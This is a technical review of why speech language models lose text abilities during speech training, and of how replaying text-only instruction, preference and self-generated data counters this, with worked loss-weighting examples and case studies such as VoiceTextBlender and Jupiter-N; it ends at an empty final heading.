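# Replaying Text-Only Instruction and Preference Data During Speech Training

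## Why a language model loses text abilities when it learns speech

A speech language model takes speech as input, produces it as output, or does both. Developers usually build one from a text language model, the backbone, which already has knowledge, can reason and follows instructions. Training the backbone further on recordings often damages these abilities, so the finished model answers typed questions less accurately than the original did or stops following typed instructions. One remedy is replay, in which developers mix text-only examples into the speech training so that the model keeps using its text abilities while it learns speech. These examples can be instructions with answers, conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, or refusals of harmful requests.

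An older design, the cascade, avoids the problem by leaving the text model unchanged. One program transcribes the speech, the text model answers the transcript, and a third program reads the answer aloud. But a transcript drops tone of voice, which is often what marks a remark as sarcastic. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) adds that errors compound from one step to the next and that running several systems in series causes delay. These drawbacks explain the interest in training speech into the language model itself.

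### Two routes from text to speech

A text model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector for each token in an embedding table, and computes on those vectors. Speech must also be converted into vectors the model can use, and developers usually do this in one of two ways.

One is to put a speech encoder and an adapter in front of the backbone. The encoder turns the waveform into a long sequence of feature vectors. The adapter maps these into the space of the text embeddings, often shortening the sequence on the way. In the notation of Peng, Puvvada and colleagues (2024), in *VoiceTextBlender*, the answer Y to a recording S and a typed prompt X is

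Y = LM([Adp(Enc(S)) ; Emb(X)])

where the brackets join the two sequences end to end. SALMONN, a model that Tang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *SALMONN*, built on a backbone of 13 billion parameters, shows the scale. Its encoders emit 50 vectors a second and its adapter condenses every 17 of them into one, so thirty seconds of audio reach the backbone as 88 vectors. The vocabulary does not change, and such models typically answer in text.

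The other route turns speech into tokens. *Beyond Encoder Fusion* (2026) describes the common method: extract features with an encoder trained on unlabelled audio, group them into clusters, replace each feature with its cluster number, and delete consecutive repeats. Each cluster number becomes a new entry in the model's vocabulary, with its own row in the embedding table. SpeechGPT and AudioPaLM work this way, and the survey *Recent Advances in Speech Language Models* (2024) calls vocabulary expansion the most widely adopted approach to modelling text and speech together. This route suits spoken output because the model can also emit the new tokens, which a decoder converts into sound.

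On either route, the same inner layers of the backbone process both text and speech.

### The terms of training

During pre-training, a backbone learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce given answers to prompts by minimising −log P(answer | prompt). Preference data consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better and the other as worse. Preference training uses these pairs to shift the model towards the better kind of answer. Much of what people call a model's alignment, including its refusal of harmful requests, comes from post-training.

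Speech training is mostly more SFT on a few tasks: recognition (writing down what a speaker said), speech translation, speech synthesis from text, and spoken question answering. The usual score for recognition is word error rate (WER), the number of word errors divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. *Retaining by Doing* compared SFT with reinforcement learning on text tasks and found that SFT caused more forgetting in both model families tested.

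Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the backbone. LoRA keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, A and B, so that the layer uses W + sBA, where s is a scaling factor. The inner dimension of A and B, called the rank, limits how much the layer can change.

### How speech training overwrites text

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on new data. Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, distinguish it from interference, in which two tasks conflict even when a network trains on both together. Their example of interference is learning to drive on the left and on the right at once; forgetting is more like learning to drive and then not driving for years. They trained networks on three tasks in a simulated 3D environment. A network trained on all three together did about as well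 as three separate networks, but one trained on the tasks in turn got worse at each as soon as training moved on. The tasks were therefore compatible, and the network lost abilities because it learned them in sequence. If text and speech are compatible in the same way, mixing text data into speech training should be enough to prevent forgetting.

In *Cross-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Speech Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured forgetting by giving the same typed questions to a speech model and to its backbone. LLaMA-Omni scored 74.26 overall on the VoiceBench question set, against 81.43 for its backbone. Instruction following fell much further, from 76.72 to 50.96 on IFEval, which checks whether an answer meets explicit requirements. When the questions were spoken, LLaMA-Omni's overall score was only 37.51. This drop from typed to spoken questions shows that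 the model doesn't treat speech and text alike, and it is larger here than the forgetting. Text replay acts directly only on the forgetting.

The forgetting begins with the training targets. A transcript is usually short, and the audio all but determines it, whereas a good answer to a typed request can be long and depends on the instruction. After training SALMONN largely on such tasks, Tang and colleagues found that it sometimes ignored its instructions and responded as if to a familiar task such as recognition. They called this task over-fitting and explained it with Bayes' rule. For audio X, instruction I and answer Y,

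P(Y | X, I) = P(Y | X) · P(I | Y, X) / P(I | X).

Training on transcripts concentrates P(Y | X) on transcript-like answers. A story or an explanation then starts with such a low probability that the instruction cannot raise it enough for the model to produce one. The same bias can appear without audio. *Factorized Delayed Streams Modeling for LLM-based Streaming ASR* (2026) reports that two baseline models, after recognition training, put 52% and 78% of their probability on special recognition tokens when tested on plain text.

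Speech data are narrow in subject matter as well. Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, sorted samples into 64 domains and found two large speech corpora bunched in a few of them, while web text covered a wide range. They define forgetting as a distance between predictions on text,

F = Σ D_KL(Q(next token | text) ‖ P(next token | text)),

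where Q is the original model, P is the speech-adapted one, and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two predict identically. Under the standard objective, F grew as they trained on more of the narrow speech. The effect on average text benchmark scores was limited, though, so a model's predictions can drift a good way from the original's before such scores show it.

The damage spreads because the weights are shared. A training step follows the gradient of the speech loss, and that gradient reaches every trainable weight, whatever else the weight is for. To a first approximation, a step of size η changes the text loss by

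ΔL_text ≈ −η ∇L_text · ∇L_speech.

When the speech and text gradients point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative and the text loss rises. If the model trains only on speech examples, the objective does not penalize this increase.

Lost abilities may barely show in the loss curve. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, fine-tuned three speech recognition models on Chinese dialects and tracked their accuracy on Mandarin. Mandarin errors could rise sharply within the first few updates while the evaluation loss changed only moderately. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, two of the models partly recovered from the initial collapse but remained less accurate on Mandarin than before fine-tuning. The study measured damage to speech recognition, so it applies to text only by analogy, but it is still a good reason to test text abilities directly during training.

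The severity of forgetting varies enormously. In an extreme case, Yano, Suzuki and Watanabe (2026), in *Adapting Text LLMs to Speech via Multimodal Depth Up-Scaling*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 48,000 hours of speech recognition data and no text-only data. Its average score on eight text benchmarks fell from 69.0 to 36.5 with full fine-tuning and to 33.4 with high-rank LoRA. Random guessing would score about 34. When the researchers asked the fully fine-tuned model to translate a spoken sentence into French, it repeated the word "in".

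Hsu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found milder and more uneven effects in *Is Text All You Need?*. They adapted part of a 7-billion-parameter model to speech recognition, emotion recognition and spoken reasoning questions. Its IFEval score fell by 12 points, while its score on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, rose by 2.3. The reasoning questions may have protected some abilities. Across these studies, the heaviest losses came from training on transcripts alone, as the account above predicts, although the models also differ in size and architecture.

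### Where the damage arises

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Textual Capability Degradation in Speech LLMs via Parameter Importance Analysis*, studied the loss of text abilities by examining the network's weights. They trained models with the LLaMA-Omni design, which uses an encoder and an adapter, on spoken conversations, with backbones of 1 and 8 billion parameters. They defined the importance of each weight θ as the change in loss if that weight were set to zero, and estimated it as |θ · ∂L/∂θ|.

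To check the estimate, they deleted weights and measured perplexity, a score of how badly a model predicts text. Deleting the most important 3% of weights in the larger model raised its perplexity on text input from 3.12 to about 260,000. Deleting the least important 3% raised it to 3.19, and deleting a random 3% raised it to 5.47.

The researchers then compared how much each layer mattered for text before and after speech training. In the smaller model, importance originally peaked in the later-middle layers, and full fine-tuning moved the peak to a much earlier layer. In the larger model, importance fell across all layers, but its pattern across them stayed the same. In both models, the middle and last few layers lost relative importance, and the researchers propose that this shift is the main internal cause of the lost text ability.

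Two remedies kept the profile close to the original and preserved more of the text ability than full fine-tuning did. One slowed learning in the layers that matter most for text, to 60% of the normal rate in the most important layer. The other used LoRA at a low rank. The original 8-billion-parameter model scored 58.7% on typed Web Questions, a factual question set. Accuracy fell to 55.7% after full fine-tuning, but only to 57.6% with the slowed layers and 56.7% with LoRA. Spoken accuracy was also higher with both remedies, at 39.6% with the slowed layers and 42.9% with LoRA, compared with 38.7% after full fine-tuning.

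This is consistent with the proposed cause but does not establish it. The smaller model had the more severe shift but lost fewer points on both typed question sets (0.7 against 4.7 on one, and 2.4 against 3.0 on the other). The size of the shift therefore does not predict the size of the loss across models. Both tests measured only question answering, so they do not show whether instruction following and refusals depend on the same layers.

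### Replay and its alternatives

Replay means mixing data that represent earlier training into later training, so that the model keeps its earlier abilities. Rolnick and colleagues showed that replay can work well in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. Their method, CLEAR, stored past experience, trained on an even mix of old and new, and penalised the network for drifting from its earlier behaviour. On one of the three tasks, the average score was 18.0 for plain sequential training, 31.4 with CLEAR and 32.4 for training on everything at once. When old experience made up only a quarter of the mix, the score was still 30.3.

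Developers of speech models can seldom copy this exactly, because most companies that release a backbone do not release its training data. Work on images suggested an alternative. *VILA* (Lin, Yin and colleagues, 2023) trained Llama-2 on pictures with short captions, and its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, fell from 46.0% to 28.8%. Training on web pages that interleave pictures with longer text lowered it only to 40.7%. *VILA* then added one million text-only instruction examples to the final fine-tuning of the model trained on web pages, which raised its accuracy to 51.4%. Llama-2 fine-tuned on the same text without any pictures scored 51.2%, so training on pictures no longer lowered the MMLU score. Accuracy on the visual tasks also rose. Lin and colleagues concluded that the text abilities had been "hidden" and not "forgotten", since so little text restored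 them.

There is some evidence that speech training hides text abilities rather than erasing them. Tang and colleagues recovered SALMONN's ability to tell stories and answer questions just by turning down the LoRA scaling factor, though the model then did worse on the tasks it had been trained on. But hiding probably doesn't explain all of the loss. In *Factorized Delayed Streams Modeling for LLM-based Streaming ASR*, the adapted models still predicted text much worse than the original, even after the researchers excluded the special recognition tokens from the calculation.

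Replay also works between languages in speech recognition. *MEUSLI* (2026) reports that training a multilingual recogniser on Ukrainian raised its Spanish WER from 4.09% to 90.34%, and that replaying 1,000 samples from each earlier language kept it to 4.82%. To preserve text abilities, Peng and colleagues followed VILA and mixed text conversations into the training of VoiceTextBlender. *Analyzing Mitigation Strategies for Catastrophic Forgetting in End-to-End Training* (Hsiao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared remedies for models trained on recognition, synthesis and spoken question answering in successive stages.

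Alternatives to replay include freezing the backbone, LoRA and weight merging. Freezing the backbone preserves its text abilities but tends to weaken speech understanding. In tests by Wang, Li and colleagues, Freeze-Omni scored 54.72 on spoken questions, while its backbone scored 79.14 on typed ones. LoRA limits how much the weights can change, but *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Transfer via Model Merging* (2024) cites evidence that models trained with it forget less but also learn less. Weight merging combines the weights of separately trained models, and *Unlocking Speech-Text Compositional Powers* (2026) reports that a method of this kind kept the text model's abilities while adding speech.

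Compared with these, replay has a drawback that Yano and colleagues point out. It needs additional text, and the cost of training grows in proportion. Whether replay is worthwhile therefore depends on how much text the mix needs, how much that text reduces speech skill, and whether replay preserves the model's alignment as well as its benchmark scores.

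## How replay works: the loss, the batch and the choice of text

Speech training on its own minimises L_speech, the average loss on speech examples. Replay gives a fraction p of the weight to text-only examples, so the model minimises

L_mix = (1 − p) · L_speech + p · L_text.

Dividing both sides by 1 − p gives another form of the same objective:

L_mix / (1 − p) = L_speech + λ · L_text, where λ = p / (1 − p).

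Multiplying a loss by a constant does not move its minimum, so both forms have the same solution. A text share of 15% corresponds to λ = 0.15 / 0.85 ≈ 0.18, and a share of 50% to λ = 1. The constant changes the size of the gradient, but Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, largely cancels this difference by dividing each step by the recent size of the gradients.

With replay, the earlier estimate of how one training step changes the text loss becomes

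ΔL_text ≈ −η [(1 − p) ∇L_text · ∇L_speech + p ‖∇L_text‖²].

The squared term is never negative, so the text part of the step lowers the text loss whatever the speech part does. The size of this effect depends on the text as well as on p. If the original model already fits the replayed text as well as it can, ∇L_text is near zero at the start, and replay does almost nothing until speech training moves the weights. The gradient then grows and pulls them back. If the original model does not fit the text, replay pulls the weights towards new values from the first step.

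### One training step

At each training step in VoiceTextBlender (Peng et al.), the data loader randomly picks data types with fixed probabilities and fills a mini-batch with examples of those types. The types are text-only conversations, speech recognition and translation, questions about a recording, and prompts in which synthetic speech replaces some of the sentences. The loss is the usual SFT loss, −log P(Y | S, X), except that a text-only example has no recording S.

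The loss is computed only on the model's replies, including every reply in a multi-turn conversation, and the user's turns serve as context. Speech examples supply gradients for the encoder, the adapter and the LoRA matrices in the backbone. Text examples bypass the encoder and adapter, so they supply gradients only for the LoRA matrices, which are also the only weights through which this training can harm the model's handling of text.

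Other developers mix the data differently. *InstructAlign* (Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues, 2023) taught a text model new languages and alternated old and new examples one by one, so half of every batch was replay. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) shuffled all the data into one corpus and trained on it once, so the sizes of the datasets determined the overall share of text. With random drawing, unlike strict alternation, the share can vary from batch to batch.

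### What a text share counts

"20% text" can mean 20% of the examples, the batches, the tokens or the sampling weight, and these shares can differ widely. For example, consider a hypothetical training set of 200 text-only examples with 400-token answers and 800 speech recognition examples with 25-token transcripts. Text-only data makes up 20% of the examples, but its answers contain 200 × 400 = 80,000 tokens, while the transcripts contain 800 × 25 = 20,000. It therefore makes up 80% of the tokens used to compute the loss.

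Which of these figures acts as p in the objective depends on how the training code averages the loss. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), a report on a model for images and text, gives a formula that covers the common choices. If example i has n_i answer tokens and an average loss of ℓ_i per token, then

L = Σ n_i^α ℓ_i / Σ n_i^α.

With α = 1 the code averages over tokens, and with α = 0 it averages over examples. With α = ½ each example counts in proportion to the square root of its length. For the invented training set, the results are:

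| Averaging | Weight of one text example (one transcript = 1) | Text share of the loss weight | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per example (α = 0) | 1 | 20% | 0.25 |
| Square root (α = ½) | 4 | 50% | 1 |
| Per token (α = 1) | 16 | 80% | 4 |

The data are the same in every row, but λ varies by a factor of sixteen. Per-example averaging is the least favourable to replay here because it gives a 400-token explanation the same total weight as a 25-token transcript, so each explanation token counts one-sixteenth as much as a transcript token.

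Several developers have adopted the square root as a compromise. *LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026), which describes another model for images and text, reports fine-tuning examples whose lengths differed by up to two orders of magnitude. Per-token averaging let long examples dominate the gradient, and per-example averaging encouraged short answers. *Youtu-VL 2.0* used per-token averaging for most of its training and switched to the square root for contexts of 256,000 tokens. In *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence*, Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026) used the square root for Audex, an NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters that understands and generates speech.

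Even with the same formula and data, text's share of the weight also depends on which examples the code averages over. Suppose the invented examples go into batches of ten, and the code averages over the tokens within each batch. If every batch holds two text examples and eight transcripts, text receives 80% of the weight. If each batch holds only one kind, there are 20 text batches and 80 speech batches, and every batch counts equally, so text receives 20%.

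Song, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Length-Based Training*, isolated this effect in a small model that predicts speech tokens and was trained without text. When they grouped recordings of similar length in the first pass through the data, perplexity fell slightly, from 31.86 to 31.68. The gain vanished when they changed only the averaging rule, dividing each batch's loss by a fixed number instead of by its own token count. They also point out that weights in the loss do not translate directly into the sizes of Adam's updates. A text share of 80% in the loss is therefore only a rough guide to how much the text changes the model.

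Audex represents speech with 50 tokens a second, so ten seconds of speech output is a 500-token target, longer than the text answers in the invented case. Therefore, although per-token averaging gives text more weight than speech recognition, it can give speech synthesis even more.

In published mixes, text's share also depends on how it is measured. Text-only data were about 8% of Audex's examples but 63% of its tokens. VoiceTextBlender gave text a sampling weight of 15%, but each processor took four speech examples and one text example at a time. A reported text share means little unless the developers also give its unit and the averaging rule.

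### Original post-training data

The developers' own post-training data is the closest match to what the backbone learned. Peng and colleagues had no access to the data behind the official chat versions of their backbone, so they fine-tuned the base model on their own text conversations and later replayed the same conversations during speech training.

Cahyawijaya and colleagues replayed varying amounts of the original instruction data of BLOOMZ, a multilingual text model, while training its 560-million-parameter version on seven regional languages of Indonesia. They tested whether the model could still classify sentiment in English and Indonesian. The original model had an average F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 61.2. With one of their training tasks, the score fell to 53.3 without replay and rose to 64.2 with 100,000 replayed examples. Performance on the new languages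 also improved as they replayed more data.

Kong and colleagues replayed the text data from the supervised fine-tuning of Audex's backbone, and most of the finished model's text scores stayed close to the backbone's. Long contexts were an exception. The researchers had left out text examples longer than 200,000 tokens. On a test of finding a fact hidden in a long document, Audex scored 99.4% at 256,000 tokens, against 100% for the backbone, and 83.4% at one million tokens, against 99.0%. These results are consistent with replay protecting mainly the lengths it covers, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

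A second run shows that training can fail even with the original data. Kong and colleagues started from the pre-trained model, before any SFT, and trained it on the text and audio tasks together in a single stage. This model matched the one trained in several stages on most tests, but at 256,000 tokens it found only 6.0% of the hidden facts, while the multi-stage model found 99.3%. They suggest that long texts and long recordings are too different for the model to learn at the same time. The multi-stage model had finished its text SFT before training on any audio, so the text in later stages maintained an ability it already had.

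SFT data also omit what the backbone later learned from preference training or reinforcement learning. Kong and colleagues dealt with this by doing reinforcement learning after the speech training. Developers who start from a finished chat model cannot do that, and replaying its SFT data may shift the model back towards how it behaved just after SFT.

### Proxy data

When the original data are unavailable, developers substitute other text. Hsiao and colleagues, for example, used the public Magpie-Air dataset in their speech experiments. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Transfer via Model Merging* gives the most detailed account of how to build such a substitute, though for language transfer rather than speech. The researchers adapted two English-centred models to Bulgarian and German without knowing what the models had originally trained on, so they approximated that data with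 web pages (50% of the mix), English Wikipedia (27%), computer code (8%) and instruction datasets (15%). The mix came to about 17 billion tokens, including four repetitions of each instruction dataset.

They compared this mix with a minimal version containing only web pages. After Bulgarian training with the minimal version, Mistral-7B's average English benchmark score fell from its original 59.8 to 51.4. With the fuller mix, it rose to 62.0. The average Bulgarian score was 43.7 with the minimal version and 52.2 with the fuller mix. The fuller mix scored higher in both languages, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of breadth, because the fuller mix also had more tokens (17 billion against 10 billion).

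The model's English scores rose, but the researchers warn that instruction data can raise benchmark scores directly. They therefore measured forgetting by the loss on English documents kept out of training. Even with the fuller mix, that loss increased from 1.883 to 1.967, which means the model became worse at predicting English text. They conclude that approximate replay cannot fully prevent forgetting, though they had no original data to compare it with.

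Proxy data can miss whatever its collectors did not include. The instruction datasets in this mix covered general assistance, mathematics and programming, and none was a collection of refusals. Proxy data may also lack conversations with several turns. All of VoiceTextBlender's speech data was single-turn, so its only multi-turn examples were text conversations. Peng and colleagues found that the model could nevertheless hold multi-turn conversations that mixed speech and text. With a single-turn proxy dataset, the training data would have contained no multi-turn examples.

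Proxy answers also come from a source other than the backbone. They may be longer, blunter or less cautious than the backbone's own answers, and training on them teaches the model to write that way.

### Self-generated replay

The original model can write the replay text itself, before speech training begins. Training on these samples has a useful mathematical property. Let P₀ be the original model, P_θ the current one, and x a text that the original model might write. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original to the current model is

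KL(P₀ ‖ P_θ) = E[log P₀(x) − log P_θ(x)],

where E is the average over texts drawn from P₀. Splitting the average in two gives

KL(P₀ ‖ P_θ) = E[−log P_θ(x)] − H(P₀),

where H(P₀) = E[−log P₀(x)] is the entropy of the original model's output. The original model no longer changes, so H(P₀) is a constant. The other term is the ordinary next-token loss, because log P_θ(x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens in x. The average loss on a batch of the original model's samples is therefore an estimate of KL(original‖current) plus a constant, and its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the KL.

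Cuervo and colleagues defined forgetting as a divergence of this kind, so self-generated replay penalises forgetting almost by definition. KL is at its minimum of zero when the two models agree, so the text gradient averages zero at the start and grows only as the current model drifts, like the pull of the spring described earlier. The derivation assumes the samples come from the original model's full distribution. If developers sample at a low temperature, which favours the most likely tokens, the current model learns to imitate that narrower distribution instead.

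For text from another source Q, the same algebra gives

E_Q[−log P_θ(x)] = KL(Q ‖ P_θ) + H(Q).

The loss is now lowest at Q, so next-token training on proxy data makes the model write more like the people or models that wrote that data. This helps preserve the original model only as far as it already resembled them.

Developers can avoid this by penalising the KL directly. They run the frozen original model alongside the current one and compare their next-token predictions at every position in the text. The text then supplies only the contexts, and the targets come from the original model. Even on proxy text, this penalty is zero when the model has not changed.

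The direct penalty is also less noisy. Suppose the original model gives one possible next word a probability of 70% and another 30%. A sample contains only one of them, and next-token training treats that word as the only right answer. Many samples would average out to 70% and 30%, but the direct penalty uses both probabilities every time. It requires either an extra pass through the original model or storage for its predictions.

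Either way, the penalty covers only the contexts in the replayed text. If developers give the original model prompts and replay its answers, the derivation holds for each prompt separately, and the choice of prompts determines what replay protects. To protect refusals, they must include harmful requests, so that the original model's refusals become training targets. Protecting behaviour late in a conversation requires prompts that include earlier turns.

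### Testing the two losses

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, compared the two losses on text models. They wrote the objective as L_downstream + λ · L_replay, where L_downstream is the loss on the new task. They began with a 2-million-parameter model that learned four tasks in sequence on three-digit numbers: addition, reversing the digits, sorting them, and addition modulo 1000. Under ordinary training, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed. They then tried freezing a copy of the model before each new task and having it generate examples of the earlier ones. Mixing these examples into training eliminated the forgetting without any stored data.

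They next trained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. The direct KL penalty reduced forgetting most, whether the replay text was real pre-training data or self-generated. Next-token training on replay text was only slightly less effective. LoRA without replay learned less mathematics than full fine-tuning and forgot more. With λ = 10, replay text made up about 91% of the loss weight. But by default a replay batch was a quarter the size of a new-task batch, so replay supplied only about 20% of the examples.

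The two losses gave different results when Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Meta has not released Llama's pre-training data, so they used the training data of OLMo 3, an open model, as a proxy. They measured forgetting by average accuracy on three tests of knowledge and reasoning (MMLU, CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge). The direct KL penalty almost completely prevented forgetting with either proxy or self-generated text. Next-token training on the proxy text caused more forgetting than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that the model was learning a second new distribution on top of Verilog, which the algebra for Q predicts.

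This result should worry developers of speech models, who mostly combine proxy data with next-token loss. The combination can work, since VILA and the Bulgarian experiments had good results with it. Their mixes contained instruction data, which may be closer to what the tests measure than raw pre-training text is. But the same text can preserve or damage a model depending on the loss, and a direct KL penalty makes the choice of text less risky.

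A chat model sampled for replay text may be poor at inventing the user's side of a conversation, because its post-training usually leaves user turns out of the loss. When Marek and colleagues gave Llama only the token that marks the start of a text, it produced documents like those in pre-training, such as the title of a medical trial, an essay on Cinderella and a Python program. Replaying these documents protected the knowledge scores, but they contain hardly any situations in which a chat model follows instructions or refuses a request. Marek and colleagues did not test whether those behaviours survived.

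Replay did not always prevent forgetting. A model has limited capacity for information, and one that has used most of it must overwrite something to learn more. Marek and colleagues trained two 6-million-parameter models on English, one with 20 tokens of text per parameter and the other with 17,000. Under a KL penalty on self-generated text, the lightly trained model learned Spanish without losing English, but the heavily trained one could learn Spanish only by losing English, with λ controlling the trade-off. This could matter for speech, because developers often train small backbones on a great deal of text to keep running costs low. The Llama result suggests that a heavily trained 1-billion-parameter model can still have capacity for a new task, though Verilog may need less capacity than speech.

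Lower learning rates also reduced forgetting but needed proportionally more steps to reach the same loss on the new task. With replay, the models could train at a high rate without much forgetting, so shorter training may offset some of the extra computation replay requires. Most of these experiments used models with 46 million parameters or fewer, and none used speech.

### Combining the sources in Jupiter-N

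Drayson's Jupiter-N shows how a developer can combine original and self-generated text in a large model. It is a text model built from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters and public training data. Drayson used LoRA to teach it Welsh, British customs and work at a computer's command line. The replay had three parts:

- 15,000 examples from Nemotron's own instruction data
- 8,200 answers that the unmodified Nemotron wrote to prompts from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations
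- about 2,000 of Nemotron's worked-out chains of reasoning

Together they made up 22% of the examples but only about 10% of the tokens, because the command-line sessions averaged nearly 20,000 tokens each. The new data were therefore longer than the replay, unlike in speech recognition. The replay's share of the loss may have been different again, since Drayson trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens and computed the loss only on the model's turns.

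Earlier trials on a 4-billion-parameter version suggested that self-generated text alone might not be enough. The original small model scored 88.7% on IFEval and 85.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After fine-tuning without synthetic replay, it scored 86.1% and 81.7%. With synthetic replay, it scored 88.2% on IFEval but only 81.1% on GSM8K. The replay prompts came from chat and instruction following, so they may have contained too little mathematics. Drayson changed other training settings between these runs, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Because a gap remained on IFEval, Drayson added the original instruction data to the final mix.

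The full-size model kept its earlier abilities. It scored 94.0% on GSM8K, against 93.6% for Nemotron. On IFEval, it matched Nemotron with reasoning on and scored about one point higher with reasoning off. Its completion rate for harmful tasks on AgentHarm, a test of malicious requests to AI agents, fell from 78.6% to 73.4% with reasoning off and from 55.4% to 53.8% with reasoning on. Drayson did not train a full-size version without replay, so replay may explain only part of this result. LoRA and a low learning rate would also have limited forgetting.

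The safety result is especially hard to attribute because none of the three replay sources was chosen for its refusals. Performance on long contexts is also an open question, because Nemotron accepts up to one million tokens, about 500 times the length of Jupiter-N's training sequences, and Drayson's evaluation included no test of long documents.

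## Joint training in one stage: VoiceTextBlender

Peng and colleagues trained their speech model, VoiceTextBlender, both with and without replay, which Drayson did not do with the full-size Jupiter-N. They built it at Carnegie Mellon University and NVIDIA in 2024 and presented it in 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. They also trained two versions using other methods meant to preserve the model's text abilities.

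The main model trains in a single stage, with text and every kind of speech data mixed throughout. Earlier developers had mostly trained in several stages. SALMONN used three and LTU used four, with more trainable weights and harder tasks at each stage. Staging makes training more stable, but developers have to decide which parts of the network to train on which tasks, and in what order. Peng and colleagues wanted to avoid these choices.

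### The model

The speech encoder comes from Canary, NVIDIA's model for speech recognition and translation, and has 609 million parameters. It emits one vector for every 80 milliseconds of audio. The adapter has two Conformer layers, which combine attention with convolution, and 52 million randomly initialized parameters. The adapter does not shorten the sequence, so thirty seconds of speech reach the backbone as 375 vectors, compared with 88 in SALMONN.

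The backbone is Gemma, a Google model with 2.5 billion parameters, which the researchers had already fine-tuned on text conversations. They added LoRA matrices of rank 32 to the linear layers in its attention and feed-forward blocks. These matrices have 36 million parameters, about 1.4% as many as the backbone. They also trained all of the encoder's and adapter's parameters, so the LoRA matrices were only about 5% of the 697 million trainable parameters. Training took 20 hours on 64 A100 GPUs.

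### Turning text prompts into speech

Most of the speech data is for recognition and translation. This part contains 32.8 million examples and 85,000 hours of audio in English, German, Spanish and French. Each combination of task and language has a single fixed instruction, so these examples give the model little practice in reading instructions.

The spoken question answering data is slightly more varied. The researchers gave transcripts of 20,000 hours of English recordings to a larger Gemma model, which wrote a question and answer about each transcript. For one about opening a lid, it wrote the question "What should be opened?" and the answer "The lid." The answers tend to be short, and the question is always typed. SALMONN had been trained on similar data, and when Peng and colleagues gave it purely spoken instructions, it tended to transcribe them instead of following them.

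They therefore made a third kind of speech data, which they call mixed-modal. They started with single-turn examples from Alpaca and Magpie, two public sets of text instructions with answers. For each example, a script did the following:

1. It picked one or more consecutive sentences at random from the user's prompt.
2. A speech synthesis model read them aloud.
3. The recording replaced those sentences in the prompt, and the written answer stayed the same.

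Peng and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt of three sentences. The middle one, "I'm learning about the future of AI", becomes audio, while the other two stay typed. The recording can also come at the beginning or end of a prompt, or replace all of it.

Because the answer does not change, the model has to respond to the spoken sentence as it would to the typed one. This trains the encoder and adapter to produce vectors that the backbone can use in place of the words. The answers are also longer and more varied than transcripts, which should weaken the bias towards transcribing everything. The main drawback is that all the audio came from one synthesis model, so it covers few acoustic conditions. The mixed-modal set had about 310,000 examples and 546 hours of audio, or roughly six seconds per example.

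*InSerter* (2025) applies much the same idea to pre-training. Its developers sampled segments from a text corpus of about 610 billion tokens and synthesised them in 10,000 voices. This produced 301,540 hours of speech, about 550 times as much as in VoiceTextBlender's mixed-modal data.

### How much text the model saw

Peng and colleagues gave text a sampling weight of 0.15 and trained for 100,000 steps. Each GPU took one example at a time from the text data and four from the speech data. Suppose that 0.15 is the chance of drawing a text batch at a given step. The expected numbers of examples are then

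text: 100,000 × 0.15 × 64 × 1 = 960,000

speech: 100,000 × 0.85 × 64 × 4 = 21,760,000.

On this reading, text makes up only 4.2% of the examples. The training set has just 94,000 text conversations, so the model passes over each of them about ten times. The same calculation for the other data gives:

| Data | Sampling weight | Examples available | Examples drawn | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text conversations | 0.1500 | 94,000 | 960,000 | 10.2 |
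| Recognition and translation | 0.7556 | 32.8 million | 19.3 million | 0.6 |
| Spoken question answering | 0.0378 | 4.1 million | 968,000 | 0.2 |
| Mixed-modal (Alpaca) | 0.0189 | 55,300 | 484,000 | 8.7 |
| Mixed-modal (Magpie) | 0.0378 | 254,500 | 968,000 | 3.8 |

The model would therefore see the small instruction datasets many times and finish only part of the recognition data.

The paper does not settle whether this reading is right. Its data loading follows *EMMeTT* (Żelasko, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which describes two ways of combining text and speech. One randomly chooses either text or speech at each step, as the calculation assumes. The other takes a batch of each at every step and merges them. The software offers both options and lets users set the probabilities for the random choice, according to NVIDIA's documentation, *Lhotse Dataloading*. If VoiceTextBlender merged its batches,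 every GPU would process one text example and four speech examples per step. Text would then make up 20% of the examples, and the model would go through the conversations 68 times. A third possibility is that the 0.15 applies to individual examples, which would make text 15% of them.

The random choice seems more likely, because a sampling weight for text would have no obvious purpose if every step included text. Żelasko and colleagues also used the random choice in all their reported experiments. If so, text can have 15% of the weight in the loss despite being only 4% of the examples, provided that the code averages the loss within each batch and counts all batches equally. A developer who copied the recipe by shuffling 15% text examples into a speech dataset would then use more than three times as much text as Peng and colleagues did.

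Batch sizes can also raise the share of text. Żelasko and colleagues chose text and speech with equal probability, but in one of their models the average text batch held 251 examples and the average speech batch held 30 recordings, so text made up about 89% of the examples.

### With and without text

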